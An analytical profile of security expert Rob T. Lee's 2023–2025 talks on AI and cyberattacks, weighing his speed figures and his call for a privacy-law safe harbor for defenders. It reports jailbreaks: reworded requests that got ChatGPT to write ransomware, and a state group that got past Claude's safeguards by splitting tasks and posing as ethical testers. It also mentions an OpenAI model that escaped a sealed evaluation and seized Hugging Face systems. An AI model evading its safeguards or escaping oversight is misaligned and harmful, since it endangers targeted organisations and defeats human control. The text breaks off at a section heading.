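# Rob T. Lee's talks, keynotes and interviews on AI security, 2023–2025

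## Who Rob T. Lee is, and his first appearances on ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

Rob T. Lee is an American specialist in digital forensics and incident response (DFIR), the work of finding out what an intruder did inside a computer network and containing the damage. He taught for more than 25 years at SANS Institute, a US organisation that trains and certifies cybersecurity staff, and became its chief of research and later its Chief AI Officer. From 2023 to 2025 he spoke about AI at SANS's own summits, on podcasts, in the press and at RSAC, a large annual security conference in San Francisco formerly called the RSA Conference. He came to argue that AI gives attackers speed and reach, that privacy law slows down the people trying to stop them, and that companies that ban AI at work lose sight of how their staff use it.

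Lee has since become the first Chief AI Officer of Dragos, a company that sells security for the computers running power plants, waterworks and factories. Dragos (2026) announced his appointment on 4 November 2026. The SANS Technology Institute, SANS's college, now calls him the "former" Chief AI Officer on its faculty page, *Rob T. Lee*, though it still lists him as a professor and has left the old title in the heading. At Dragos he reports to the founder, Robert M. Lee, who has also taught at SANS.

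### From the Air Force to SANS

In Modus Create's *Conversations with Chief Innovators Ep 9* (2025), Lee recalled studying astronautical engineering at the Air Force Academy, intending to work on spacecraft, until a colour-vision problem shut him out of space operations. He also got into trouble there for email spoofing (sending messages under a forged sender's address). Senior generals traced the messages to him and offered him a place in the 609th Information Warfare Squadron. An older biography, SANS Institute's *Rob Lee*, describes the 609th as the first operational unit in the US military to focus on information operations, and Lee as a founding member. He later led computer-crime investigations for the Air Force, and then worked with defence and intelligence agencies as technical lead of a team that looked for software vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them.

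Lee told the podcast We're In! in a 2025 episode, *The Offense Catch-Up Game*, that he began pursuing state hackers in 1998 with the Moonlight Maze investigations. He described Moonlight Maze as one of the first official Russian-based attacks on US laboratories, and said it led to the military task force for network defence that later became US Cyber Command. He spent five years as a director at Mandiant, an incident-response company, where he co-wrote the first M-Trends report. It covered "advanced persistent threats", which are patient, well-funded intruders who usually work for a government. People in the field warned that Mandiant could not name China because the information was classified. Lee answered that Mandiant was seeing the evidence in its own investigations.

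Those years gave him a firm view of who attacks whom. He tells military commanders that people who leave the service are going to the front line, which is now banks, hospitals and the power grid. In his later warnings about AI, he builds on this view and asks what happens when someone without a government's budget gets a government's capabilities.

Within the profession, though, people know him mainly as a teacher. He created the SIFT Workstation, a forensics toolkit, and co-wrote two SANS courses on Windows forensics and incident response. He designed the Windows course with police officers in mind, few of whom have computer science degrees, and taught them to treat the traces on a machine as a detective treats fingerprints. These traces can show which program ran, whether someone started it from the taskbar or a menu, and whether downloads stay in the downloads folder or are filed elsewhere.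 Enough of them reveal habits that point to a particular person. On We're In!, Lee predicted that the next challenge to such evidence would be "prove it to me it's not AI". His answer, a practitioner's judgement for which he cited no test, was that an AI would have to monitor and replicate the person's whole daily routine to fake it.

Lee taught at SANS as a contractor for nearly 20 years, between investigations, and said in 2025 that he had been an employee for only four years. He was in charge of the curriculum when ChatGPT appeared, and SANS still billed him as chief of research in the spring of 2025. The SANS web page for a 2023 summit now lists him with his later AI title, which he didn't get until about two years after the event.

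### What SANS sells, and to whom

SANS dates from 1989. By its own count in *Cybersecurity Training, Degrees and Resources*, it sells more than 60 courses and trains over 40,000 security professionals a year. Its affiliate GIAC issues certifications, and its college grants degrees. Its customers are security staff and their employers, in companies and government. SANS has also aimed its AI events at chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's defences.

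Lee pointed out on We're In! that plenty of what SANS produces is free, though he conceded that the rest are products. But the free material also advertises the paid material. SANS's e-book of predictions for 2023 has a few pages of expert comment, followed by a catalogue of new courses. SANS streamed selected talks from its 2024 AI summit, advertised under the heading *Leveraging AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), for free, but kept the hands-on workshops for people who came to Las Vegas. The 2025 summit in Denver had an exhibition hall for sponsors and a separate track where vendors such as Fortinet, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks presented. Someone who wrote a SANS course on offensive AI led a workshop there on writing malware with AI.

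SANS therefore gains when security staff believe their skills are going out of date. Its warnings may still be true, but a figure given at a SANS event needs tracing to whoever measured it. At the 2026 RSAC, Lee and SANS's chief executive, James Lyne, said that AI skills were becoming essential in security jobs. They presented SANS's own research, which drew responses from more than 900 people, as SC Media reported in *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026).

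The interest can also show in statements that aren't alarming. Lee complained to Modus Create that vendors were selling the industry automation and AI products in place of people, when smart teams are what protect a company. He may well be right, but an organisation that trains people would also like its customers to think so.

### December 2022: three weeks after the launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and SANS held a free webcast about it on 21 December. The announcement quoted Lee: "It is vital to understand how this technology affects our security and privacy" (SANS Institute, 2022). The rest of his statement invited people to tune in. David Hoelzer, who wrote SANS's machine learning course, provided the announcement's list of dangers: bias, misinformation, privacy, automated attacks and malicious use.

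In the 94-minute recording, *What You Need to Know About OpenAI's New ChatGPT Bot*, Lee gave the introductions and sat on the panel. Jorge Orchilles spoke about what an attacker might do with the chatbot, and Hoelzer spoke about whether it was going to take over the world. SANS Institute later published written answers to dozens of audience questions. Hoelzer, Orchilles and a third panellist, Ed Skoudis, wrote practically all of them, and Lee wrote none.

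The answers were calm. Orchilles had not gotten anything out of ChatGPT that wasn't already in public catalogues of known attack methods. The answer to whether criminals could use it to automate ransomware was "No, it won't do the attack for you." Asked about code that would blow up water or oil pipes, Hoelzer called that "super unlikely" because, he said, the model could combine things but could not reason. Skoudis worried mainly about privacy and would not type anything private into it.

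This is evidence that SANS does not simply sell fear. Its experts had an anxious audience and a machine learning course to sell, but they told people to relax a little. Their technical judgement has not held up. Less than four years later, on its page *Rob T. Lee*, SANS described an OpenAI model that, with no human directing it, found an unknown flaw, broke out of a sealed evaluation and took control of live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lee co-wrote the initial post-mortem.

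### 2023: the host and his speakers

Lee's paragraph in the SANS Institute's e-book of predictions, *New Cyber Trends & Training in 2023* (2023), opens with "The biggest trend is AI, and that will continue through 2023." His forecast about AI was correct but gave almost no detail. The rest of the paragraph covers office leases, smaller workspaces and his expectation that remote work would become permanent for knowledge workers, and it doesn't mention attackers. The e-book's remark on ChatGPT and security skills came from his colleague Stephen Sims, who advised professionals to keep learning and work with the technology.

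Sims also gave the most concrete AI warning to come from SANS that spring. Speaking on a panel at the RSA Conference in April, he said that ChatGPT had written ransomware for him on request in November 2022. By April 2023 the updated version refused the same request, but patient rewording still got it to do much of the work, as Tech Newsday reported in *RSA Conference 2023* (2023). The guardrails, which are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, had improved but were still easy to get around. Sims demonstrated help with code, which falls well short of a working attack on a real company, and he recommended basic defences. The other panellists were Katie Nickels, Johannes Ullrich and Heather Mahalik. Lee was not on the panel, so the warning should not be attributed to him.

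A month later, on 31 May, SANS ran a five-hour online event, the *SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit* (2023), subtitled "The Dark Side of AI and the Questions You Should Be Asking". Its central question was "Can we use AI in our workplace?", which SANS said every CISO in the world was hearing. Martin Ignatovski spoke about bias, privacy and accountability in automated decisions. Kirk Trychel covered how criminals and red teams (testers who play the attacker) use language models to write custom malware. In "How to Hack an AI", Harriet Farlow explained how someone can poison a model's training data or fool a face-recognition system with specially made glasses. A high-school senior spoke about AI in education.

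Despite the dark subtitle, some of the talks covered beneficial uses of AI. Hoelzer described uses his own firm had already found for machine learning, such as monitoring logs. David Bianco of Splunk complained in his abstract that almost all the attention was going to AI's possible harms while its uses in defence were ignored.

David Cross of Oracle Cloud and Gadi Evron of Team8 gave the talk closest to Lee's later concerns. They argued that employees and business units were adopting ChatGPT faster than security teams could follow, and offered a sample policy and a paper written with 80 CISOs. The security industry now calls this problem shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved or cannot see. It later became one of the themes of Lee's advice on AI at work, but in May 2023 his guests presented it. Lee had ten minutes for opening remarks and ten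 for closing remarks and "action items".

Lee kept that role at later summits. SANS had complained that security conferences talked about AI constantly but offered little that anyone could act on, and it wanted its September 2024 summit to be more practical. The talks it chose for *A Visual Summary of SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit 2024* (2024) are all by other people. The *Agenda* (2025) for the Denver summit of 31 March and 1 April 2025 lists Sounil Yu of Knostic and Helen Oakley of SAP as keynote speakers. As well as opening and closing remarks, Lee had a fireside chat with Yu and a 20-minute slot to release SANS's guidelines on AI security controls, a larger part than in 2023.

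Very little of what Lee himself said about AI before autumn 2024 survives in writing. The titles of talks he introduced don't show what he thought of those talks.

### Late 2024: an argument of his own

Regulation is the first theme that is recognisably his. On 22 October 2024 he was the guest on the Cybersecurity Simplified episode *Is AI a Friend or Foe in Cybersecurity?* The host, Susanna Song, promised listeners a discussion of "the hidden dangers of over-regulating AI in cyber defense", the shortage of AI expertise, and the case for doing research before deploying anything. That December, in the Cybersecurity Where You Are episode *How SANS Fosters Action on Cybersecurity Trends*, he talked with Sean Atkinson and Tony Sager about the need to separate AI's different applications and about guidance for the incoming US administration.

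Lee set out the argument himself around the same time in a LinkedIn article, *AI Regulations Are Coming. Could They Put Your Business at Risk?* He calls the first AI rules a necessary step, says the "wild west" cannot last, and worries about companies violating privacy for profit. But he is also concerned that uncertain and uneven rules hurt defenders. A company that cannot tell whether a tool is lawful puts off buying it, and where the rules are strict, its security team may go without. Criminals ignore the rules, so regulators could create a situation where "attackers have access to tools that security teams are forbidden ...". The resulting break-ins would expose the personal data that privacy law exists to protect.

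That last step is clever because it appeals to the privacy regulator's own concerns, but the evidence for it is thin. Lee's main example is Apple, which held back its Apple Intelligence features from iPhone users in the EU. But Apple Intelligence is a consumer product, and the law he names, the Digital Markets Act, is about competition between large platforms. He names no security tool that any defender had to give up. He also writes that a model cannot "un-learn" data, so a developer who trained one in breach of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) would probably have to scrap it. That was overstated even in 2024, when researchers already had partial methods for removing the influence of particular data, and he gives no case of a regulator demanding that a model be scrapped. He places the Biden administration's executive order after the EU's AI Act, but the order came first, in October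 2023.

As a remedy, he proposed only that security people explain to regulators that AI protects data as well as making money. He did not yet ask for a safe harbor, a legal rule that would protect defenders from liability if they meet set conditions.

The whole article depends on the premise that attackers gain so much from AI that a defender without it is "easy prey". Lee told readers they could "bank on" attackers using AI in every way possible, but gave no examples or figures. He first gave figures in early 2025, when he began telling interviewers how much faster intrusions had become.

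## His claim that AI makes attackers faster and puts weak groups on a level with states

In the 3 September 2025 episode of We're In!, Lee said that building a state's hacking capabilities has taken hundreds of people and a great deal of money. He placed organised crime one level below states, and activists below that. He expected AI to flatten this hierarchy and called it a "leveler", because one or two people who wanted to knock out a power grid might soon have tools that only a government could build before.

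Lee's argument also concerns deterrence. A state that could black out a rival's cities usually holds back because the victim may identify it and treat the attack as an act of war. Two activists have much less to lose. Lee compared them to a group with a dirty bomb (ordinary explosives packed with radioactive material). His claim doesn't require AI to outdo the best government hackers, only to make existing skills available to people whom the threat of retaliation does not deter. He called this "theoretically possible" and said that it had not happened.

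Lee also claims that AI makes attackers faster. His *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense* lists automated reconnaissance, malware that rewrites itself every hour, and phishing campaigns that try a thousand variants in a morning. On the podcast, he compared one person sending many AI agents at a target at once to a drone swarm. If that works, the size of the attacker's team matters much less.

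When the host asked whether he had seen any of this in real break-ins, Lee said it was happening now, but he was more careful than he often is about how strong his evidence was. He was surest about deepfakes, which he said organised crime was "definitely" using in scams. He also claimed hard proof that state hackers used chatbots, because OpenAI had banned their accounts and Google had reported them on Gemini. He said the general rise in the speed of intrusions was only a reason for suspicion, and compared it to a friend suddenly putting on a lot of muscle. As for agents working through a network by themselves, he said on We're In! that "No one's detected it yet".

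He then added that such attacks might be too fast for existing defences to catch. This argument is weak because it means the lack of observed attacks cannot count as evidence against his claim. Fast intrusions also leave traces, which Lee spent 25 years teaching people to find.

### The figures from early 2025

At the start of that year he had been less careful, telling Modus Create that intrusions had already become 10 to 100 times faster "across every industry". He also said that phishing had accounted for 70% of intrusions until a year before, but that almost 60% now came from zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. He attributed the change to attackers using AI to analyse source code. He gave no source for these numbers.

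One can check the first claim against breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to others in the network. CrowdStrike, a security company, publishes an average for the intrusions it sees. Lee later cited 79 minutes for 2023, and Marcus Hutchins (2026) gives 29 minutes for 2025 in *Machine Speed is a lie*, so the average intruder became about 2.7 times faster in two years. The fastest breakout time fell from about 7 minutes to 27 seconds, a speedup of roughly 16 times. Lee's range therefore fits the fastest cases, but he was talking about whole industries, and the average speedup is far below it.

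Lee also says that the state-backed intruders he investigated a decade ago took three to six months to get from first entry to their goal, and that by 2023 this had fallen to weeks. ChatGPT was barely a year old at the end of 2023, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

The zero-day figure looks worse, partly because of what his own colleagues say. SANS Institute's *RSAC 2026* (2026) describes a warning by SANS's Joshua Wright at that year's conference that AI was about to turn zero-days "from scarcity to surplus", and that organisations then facing one or two a week might face hundreds. That warning would make little sense if zero-days had already caused most intrusions in early 2025. Wright also cited a Verizon finding that half of all critical vulnerabilities remain unpatched 55 days after a fix comes out, which means attackers seldom need a zero-day.

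Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and incident responder, as saying that serious response companies all report the same "classics": stolen credentials and exploits against unpatched devices at the network's edge. Lee may have been counting exploits of every kind as zero-days. Lee's explanation now looks stronger than his number, because researchers have since used AI to find unknown flaws in widely used software.

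### Where "47 times faster" came from

Lee gave his best-known figure at SANS's keynote panel at RSAC on 30 April 2025. He said "MIT research" showed AI agents carrying out attack sequences 47 times faster than human operators, with a 93% success rate in privilege escalation (gaining more access rights on a system than one was given). SiliconANGLE's *Balancing act* (2025) printed the quotation, and ITPro's *RSAC Conference day three* (2025) also reported that he credited MIT. The claim lost detail as the trade press repeated it. SC Media's *Cybersecurity experts warn of rising AI risks* says AI lets attackers "breach organizations" 47 times faster and with 93% success, and names Lee as the source.

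Neither outlet that covered the talk named the MIT study, and no MIT study with those figures has been found. The nearest match is *ALFA-Chains* (Tulla, Vignali and colleagues, 2025), which appeared that month. It describes a program that searches a network for chains of known exploits, including ones that escalate privileges. The program found a chain in 0.01 seconds on a network of 20 machines and in about three seconds on one of 200. This resembles Lee's remark on stage that AI was finding structural weaknesses "within seconds".

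But the program started with a complete map of the network and produced a plan, which the researchers then carried out by hand. They did not time a human doing the same work. The 0.93 in their paper is a score for how well a language model labelled the access rights that each exploit requires. Nobody outside SANS knows whether Lee had this paper in mind. If he did, the success rate he gave for break-ins was actually an accuracy score for labelling text.

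Another candidate, which would be worse, is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), a working paper that MIT Sloan had just issued. According to its subtitle, AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Beaumont and Hutchins ridiculed the paper's evidence, and MIT Sloan took it off its site, as TechRadar recounts in *Well that is awkward MIT Sloan forced to withdraw absolutely ridiculous paper*.

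In December 2025 Lee gave a different origin for the number. "We ran the math at SANS", he wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. MIT was now only one of the inputs, for work showing that agents took "seconds to minutes" where humans took hours, and he no longer cited the 93%. For the machine's time he used NodeZero, an automated testing product from Horizon3, which had achieved full privilege escalation in about 60 seconds. For the human's time he used 60 to 79 minutes, the upper figure being CrowdStrike's average. He concluded from these that AI was 120 to 158 times faster. He wrote that SANS then halved the result to be conservative and set the public number at 47.

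His arithmetic doesn't work. If humans take 60 to 79 minutes and the machine takes one, the machine is 60 to 79 times faster. To be 120 to 158 times faster, it would have to finish in 30 seconds, half the time he gives. Halving 120 and 158 gives 60 and 79 again, and 47 is outside both ranges. He also cites human intruders who broke out in about 7 minutes, and the machine is only about 7 times faster than they were.

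The comparison would be invalid even if the arithmetic were correct, because the two times measure different things. CrowdStrike's average runs from the first compromise to movement onto another machine, in real intrusions where nobody was racing and the attacker may have taken breaks. The 60 seconds is one product's time for one stage of an attack in a test. Lee deserves some credit for publishing his working, since nobody could have checked the figure without it. But he had presented 47 to a keynote audience as a measurement, and the working shows that it isn't one.

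A proper measurement would time people and AI agents pursuing the same goal on the same network. In 2026, Hutchins looked for a reliable benchmark of AI and human breakout times and found none. Others have timed AI alone. *Incalmo* (2025), a study of a system that uses language models to attack test networks, reports that the system took full control of 15 critical machines in 12 to 18 minutes and copied data out of 48 databases in 54 minutes. The security vendor Cato Networks (2026) had an agent go from outside a lab network to domain administrator, the account that controls a whole Windows network, in 40 minutes at best. One person could start a whole attack like these and leave it running, which is worrying enough, but the attacks took minutes rather than the seconds Lee had spoken of.

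By March 2026 Lee was using a lower figure on stage. Practitioners at a conference three weeks earlier had reported demonstrations in which attackers went from first entry to domain administrator in eight minutes. Replacing the 60 seconds in SANS's calculation with eight minutes makes AI 7.5 to 10 times faster than the human benchmark. But SANS kept using the old figure. On SANS Institute's *SEC536* page, the description of a talk on Lee's forensic work opens with "47 times faster than human operators" and gives no source.

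### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic detected agents running an intrusion in the same month that We're In! released Lee's remark that nobody had detected any. In November 2025 it disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 targets, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified about the case to a joint session of House Homeland Security subcommittees on 17 December, and Lee commented on the hearing in his December post.

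In Lee's account of the testimony, a human operator chose the targets and gave general direction. Claude did the reconnaissance, found weaknesses, collected credentials and stole data. People stepped in only four to six times, for critical decisions. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and telling Claude it was doing ethical security testing. Lee writes that the targets were in the US, but Anthropic had described them as spread around the world.

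The case confirmed the part of Lee's account that he had no evidence for in the podcast. It is much weaker evidence for his claim that AI puts weak groups on a level with states. The attackers were a state group with its own network for hiding where they came from, and they had built a framework to run Claude. The case shows a state using AI to save labour, but leaves open whether two activists could have done the same. It also doesn't support Lee's speed figure of 47, because no one timed human hackers on the same targets. "About 30" is the number of organisations the group targeted, not the number it broke into.

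Lee argued that the opening stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's systems, so the targets' security teams never saw them and got their first warning when the attack was already under way. He is partly right, since the planning and the writing of exploits did happen out of the targets' sight, but attackers have always prepared on machines that the victim does not monitor. The reconnaissance did reach the targets' systems, because scanning a company's network for weaknesses sends traffic to that network, whether a person or an AI does it.

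He was also unimpressed with the witnesses' remedies. When asked what the government should put first, two of the four named sharing threat information, which Lee called a human coordination solution to a problem that no longer runs at human speed. He wanted AI tools that detect and respond as fast as the attack, and he praised Google's Royal Hansen for describing some that find and repair flaws automatically. But this campaign ended because an AI company noticed it within two weeks of the first confirmed attacks, and targets learn what such a company has seen only if it tells them. Information sharing therefore looks more useful here than Lee allows, though two weeks is a long time for an agent to keep operating.

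### Whether a novice can now do it

RAND, a US research organisation, came closest to directly testing the claim that AI puts weak groups on a level with states. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) first gave hacking exercises to a mix of complete beginners and people with technical backgrounds. Participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost everyone failed the harder exercises.

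The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator needed no knowledge of security and did little beyond dealing with processes that hung.

Lee's argument was wrong about the tools most people had when he made it on We're In!, but within about eight months it was largely right about a beginner's ability to break into a vulnerable machine. This changed because AI tools moved from giving advice to taking action, as Lee had predicted when he described a swarm of agents.

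The exercises had no defenders, however, and Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need them. Such exercises also do not measure everything a state can do. On the podcast Lee mentioned Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking groups that defenders had been unable to remove completely from telecoms and critical infrastructure. Staying inside a defended network for a long time takes patience, discipline and a reason to be there. Nobody has yet shown that two amateurs with an AI agent can do this, or black out a grid.

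Evidence from actual misuse is consistent with RAND's. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who investigate misuse at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts and argue that an attacker's technical sophistication is no longer a good guide to the danger they pose. If that holds up, it supports a milder version of Lee's claim, in which the gap between weak and strong attackers has narrowed but weak groups are not on a level with states.

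### Hutchins's objection and Lee's demonstration

Hutchins, who stopped the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry in 2017, thinks talk of "machine speed" is marketing. His essay of 3 September 2026 is aimed at security vendors and doesn't name Lee, but it applies directly to Lee's argument. He writes that attacks have been automated for decades. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and a language model is slow by comparison. He adds that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT existed. He says most criminals don't use AI because they are succeeding without it, and that they could script the usual steps for moving through a company's network if they needed to.

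Lee partly concedes this when he writes that attackers can already get the 47-fold speed-up with public tools such as Metasploit, which is much older than ChatGPT. But AI agents are only partly comparable to worms. SQL Slammer did one thing very fast to every machine with the same flaw, whereas the agents in RAND's exercises worked out what to do on systems that nobody had scripted for them, which used to require a skilled person.

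Hutchins also relies on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. He puts the cost of each success at $8,000 to $42,000 and says a criminal could hire several people for that. This was a fair point about one model but a poor basis for planning, because the institute found that the success rate was still rising as it let the model work for longer, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

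In a separate test, AI agents and ten professional testers searched Stanford's computer science network for weaknesses. One agent did better than 90% of the professionals, according to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to reconcile with Hutchins's view that AI attacks are mostly "slop".

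Hutchins's argument about defence is much stronger. If an AI system spots an intruder instantly but the company needs 30 minutes to lock accounts and isolate machines, the average human attacker, who takes 29 minutes, still gets away. He would rather keep passwords where an intruder can't reach them, stop office computers from connecting to each other unnecessarily, and cut off a machine automatically when it shows clear signs of theft. These measures work at any speed of attack and don't need generative AI. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* endorses his remedies but objects that he trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times while rejecting its figure for the growth of AI-assisted attacks, which comes from the same data. The Hugging Face case also supports his argument. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* notes that, according to Hugging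 Face, a capable human could have found the same flaws, which included overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

Lee has responded by building a system that connects Claude Code to his SIFT Workstation. He showed it at RSAC on 24 March 2026, more than five months before Hutchins's essay. It took 14 minutes and 27 seconds to investigate a staged intrusion that had lasted several weeks and to produce a timeline, a list of signs of compromise and recommended repairs. SANS Institute says a human analyst would typically need about three days, which would make the system about 100 times faster if those are eight-hour working days.

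The "about three days" figure is an estimate, and SANS published no accuracy score for the system. On the same stage, Heather Barnhart, a SANS colleague who had worked on the Idaho murders case, warned of the harm a fast wrong answer can do. The killer had wiped his digital traces, and she said an AI working the case alone would have found him innocent. Lee's project therefore has people check the findings and make the decisions.

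In July 2026 Lee told Cyber Magazine (2026) that teams without AI agents "can't match the speed of AI-augmented threats regardless of their technical skill". His demonstration supports this only for the job of working out what an intruder did. That took 14 minutes instead of three days, which brings it within the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but someone still has to lock the accounts.

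## His call for a legal safe harbor for defenders who use AI

Lee blames privacy law for part of the defenders' slowness. He made this case at RSAC on 30 April 2025, in "The Five Most Dangerous New Attack Techniques", an annual SANS keynote on new methods of attack and how companies should respond. According to SANS Institute's *RSAC 2025* (2025), Ed Skoudis moderated the 45-minute session. Joshua Wright warned about employees with so many overlapping permissions that an intruder can move from one cloud service to the next. Tim Conway discussed ransomware in industrial plants and state attacks meant to wreck equipment. Heather Barnhart described break-ins that leave investigators with no traces to examine.

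Lee's item came last, under the title "AI Regulatory Threats". It was an odd choice, because regulation isn't a type of attack and an audience of security staff can't change the law. SANS Institute (2025) advised companies to govern their AI well and keep up with legal developments, while Lee asked for new legislation.

He also went further than SANS about the danger. SANS wrote that proposed privacy laws might treat some AI monitoring as unauthorised data processing. On stage, ITPro reported, Lee argued that defenders were already struggling with existing laws, and he named the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the EU's new legislation on AI and data. Anybody can check this claim against the text of those laws.

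### The argument and the 78% figure

A language model can now search all of a network's traffic data for an intruder, but to do this it needs emails, browsing history and logs, which are full of personal information. Privacy laws limit what a company may do with that information, so the security team must first remove or mask much of it, or wait for legal advice. An attacker who has stolen the same emails can immediately have an AI use them to write personalised scams. This is why Lee warned in 2024 that privacy rules can end up exposing the data they protect.

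How much this matters depends on how much data and time defenders lose because of the laws. Lee told the RSAC audience that organisations must sanitise up to 78% of their raw security data, and that this takes 7 to 12 minutes before any analysis can begin. ITPro's report of the talk gives no source for these figures. That July, Buccigrossi wrote up a SANS webcast of the talk in *The Five Most Dangerous New Cyber Attack Techniques*. He found no public references for the 78% figure or for the webcast's claim that European banks had removed 67% of their threat intelligence before sharing it with their own subsidiaries. Lee left all these numbers out of his two later posts on the subject.

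Even with a source, the 78% would be unclear because it could refer to records or to fields within records, and "up to" makes it a worst case. The delay of 7 to 12 minutes would matter during an attack, since it is between a quarter and two-fifths of the average breakout time. But a company can mask its records as it collects them, and then the delay comes before any attack starts.

Lee's best evidence concerns WHOIS, the public register of who owns each internet domain name, rather than AI. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, registrars hid most owners' details, and Lee writes that investigations of suspicious domains then took weeks instead of hours. He doesn't say who measured this, but investigators did lose a useful tool. The registrars also hid more than the GDPR required, because the body that oversees domain names let them hide the details of owners outside the EU too. Companies that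 fear a privacy law may do more than it requires, which makes defenders' work harder.

### What he wants changed

*From Asymmetry to Parity* (Lee, 2025), a white paper that RSAC published on 8 October, proposed a "cybersecurity safe harbor" that would let defenders use AI and personal data under strict safeguards. He later summed it up as immunity for organisations that defend in good faith and stay within set boundaries.

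A companion post sets out five steps. Legislators would write explicit cybersecurity exceptions into the GDPR and any future US federal privacy law. Regulators would let security teams test AI detection under supervision, in the "sandboxes" that the AI Act provides for, and turn what worked into rules. Industry would write a standard for handling the data, and companies whose AI defences met it would get the safe harbor. The US and the EU would agree on what counts as a valid security purpose. Defenders would document the delays they suffer and show legislators anonymised cases.

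The industry standard is the most valuable part, because a company could find out before an attack whether the law protected it. But Lee would leave the drafting to standards bodies and ISACs, groups that share threat information within an industry. Many of their members would be the companies that stand to gain immunity, so a regulator would have to approve the result. He relied on the EU–US Trade and Technology Council for the transatlantic agreement, but the council had last met in April 2024, before the change of administration in Washington. His call to document delays is sensible, and in making it he concedes that defenders have not yet shown legislators how much the law hinders them.

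### Pooling login records in the middle of an attack

In Lee's example, a ransomware gang locks down a hospital at 2 a.m., and the response team needs to compare login data from three continents before the next shift. Suppose the victim has offices in Frankfurt, California and Singapore. Someone logs in to an engineer's account from Frankfurt, and nine minutes later someone logs in to it from Singapore. Each office's records look normal on their own, but together they show one person in two places, so somebody has probably stolen the password.

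Defenders spot intruders partly by their usernames and IP addresses, as the Cross-Border Data Forum points out. These usually count as personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for analysing them. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own rights outweigh that interest. Recital 49, in the preamble, recognises network security as such an interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Lee complains that Recital 49 only "hints" at this and wants it in the binding text. He understates the protection defenders already have, because Article 6(1)(f) is binding and courts use the preamble to interpret it. Comparing login records during a break-in is one of the clearest cases for relying on that article.

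Moving the records out of the EU is harder. To send the Frankfurt data to investigators in California, the company needs either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contract. A company that has already signed this contract between its own offices can send the records at once, but one that calls in an outside response firm at 2 a.m. may not have signed one with that firm. The GDPR has an exception for one-off transfers that serve a company's compelling interests, but it covers only a limited number of people, which probably rules out sending the whole staff's logins.

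Lee writes that he has seen response teams take analysts off a live hunt to check data-transfer agreements. He names no company, but he has independent support. In *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, Swire cites his own earlier study of a widely used security standard, which found that limits on transfers would harm 13 of the standard's 14 key controls. He also quotes a Bank for International Settlements report, which states that defenders often "cannot easily share data across borders". Swire is a professor who works on privacy law, though he has also written on this subject with an executive of CrowdStrike, a company that analyses such data. He suggests that regulators consider a safe harbor or an exception for cross-border security data where necessary. Lee's proposal is much broader and would also cover AI that reads employees' email.

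After finding the stolen account, the AI can lock it. Lee objects that the GDPR requires human oversight of AI decisions with significant effects, and that this lengthens containment from seconds to minutes. But Article 22 restricts only fully automated decisions that have a legal effect or a similarly significant effect on a person. Losing a login for an hour is unlikely to qualify, and disconnecting an infected laptop is even less likely to. Article 22 is more likely to apply when a bank's AI freezes a customer's money, but a government can authorise such decisions by law, and the regulation's preamble mentions the security of a service as a reason for doing so.

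The company could also replace each username with a code before it pools the records. If all three offices use the same code for the same person, the two logins still match, and the analysts need to look up only one name. This works much less well for phishing, because the AI usually has to read the message itself.

### The other laws he names

California's act restricts defenders less than Lee suggests. It lets a business use personal information for security and refuse to delete records that it reasonably needs for that purpose.

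The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides a federal safe harbor of a kind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains that the act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other, protects them from liability when they follow its rules, and lets them monitor their own systems for cybersecurity purposes regardless of other laws. Lee wants to extend these protections. But the act requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat before they share anything, so the model he recommends would still involve some sanitising.

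The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but the preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour is also high-risk, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats could well be covered.

These laws seldom forbid what Lee describes, but they leave the legality of the most ambitious uses uncertain. Nobody can be sure in advance that having a language model read every employee's email is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and a GDPR fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a cautious lawyer will advise against it. Lee is right that this holds defenders back, but moving Recital 49 into the binding text would not remove the uncertainty, because the company would still have to show that reading all that email was proportionate.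 A regulator's ruling on that specific use, or an emergency rule for transfers, would help defenders more.

### What the limits protect

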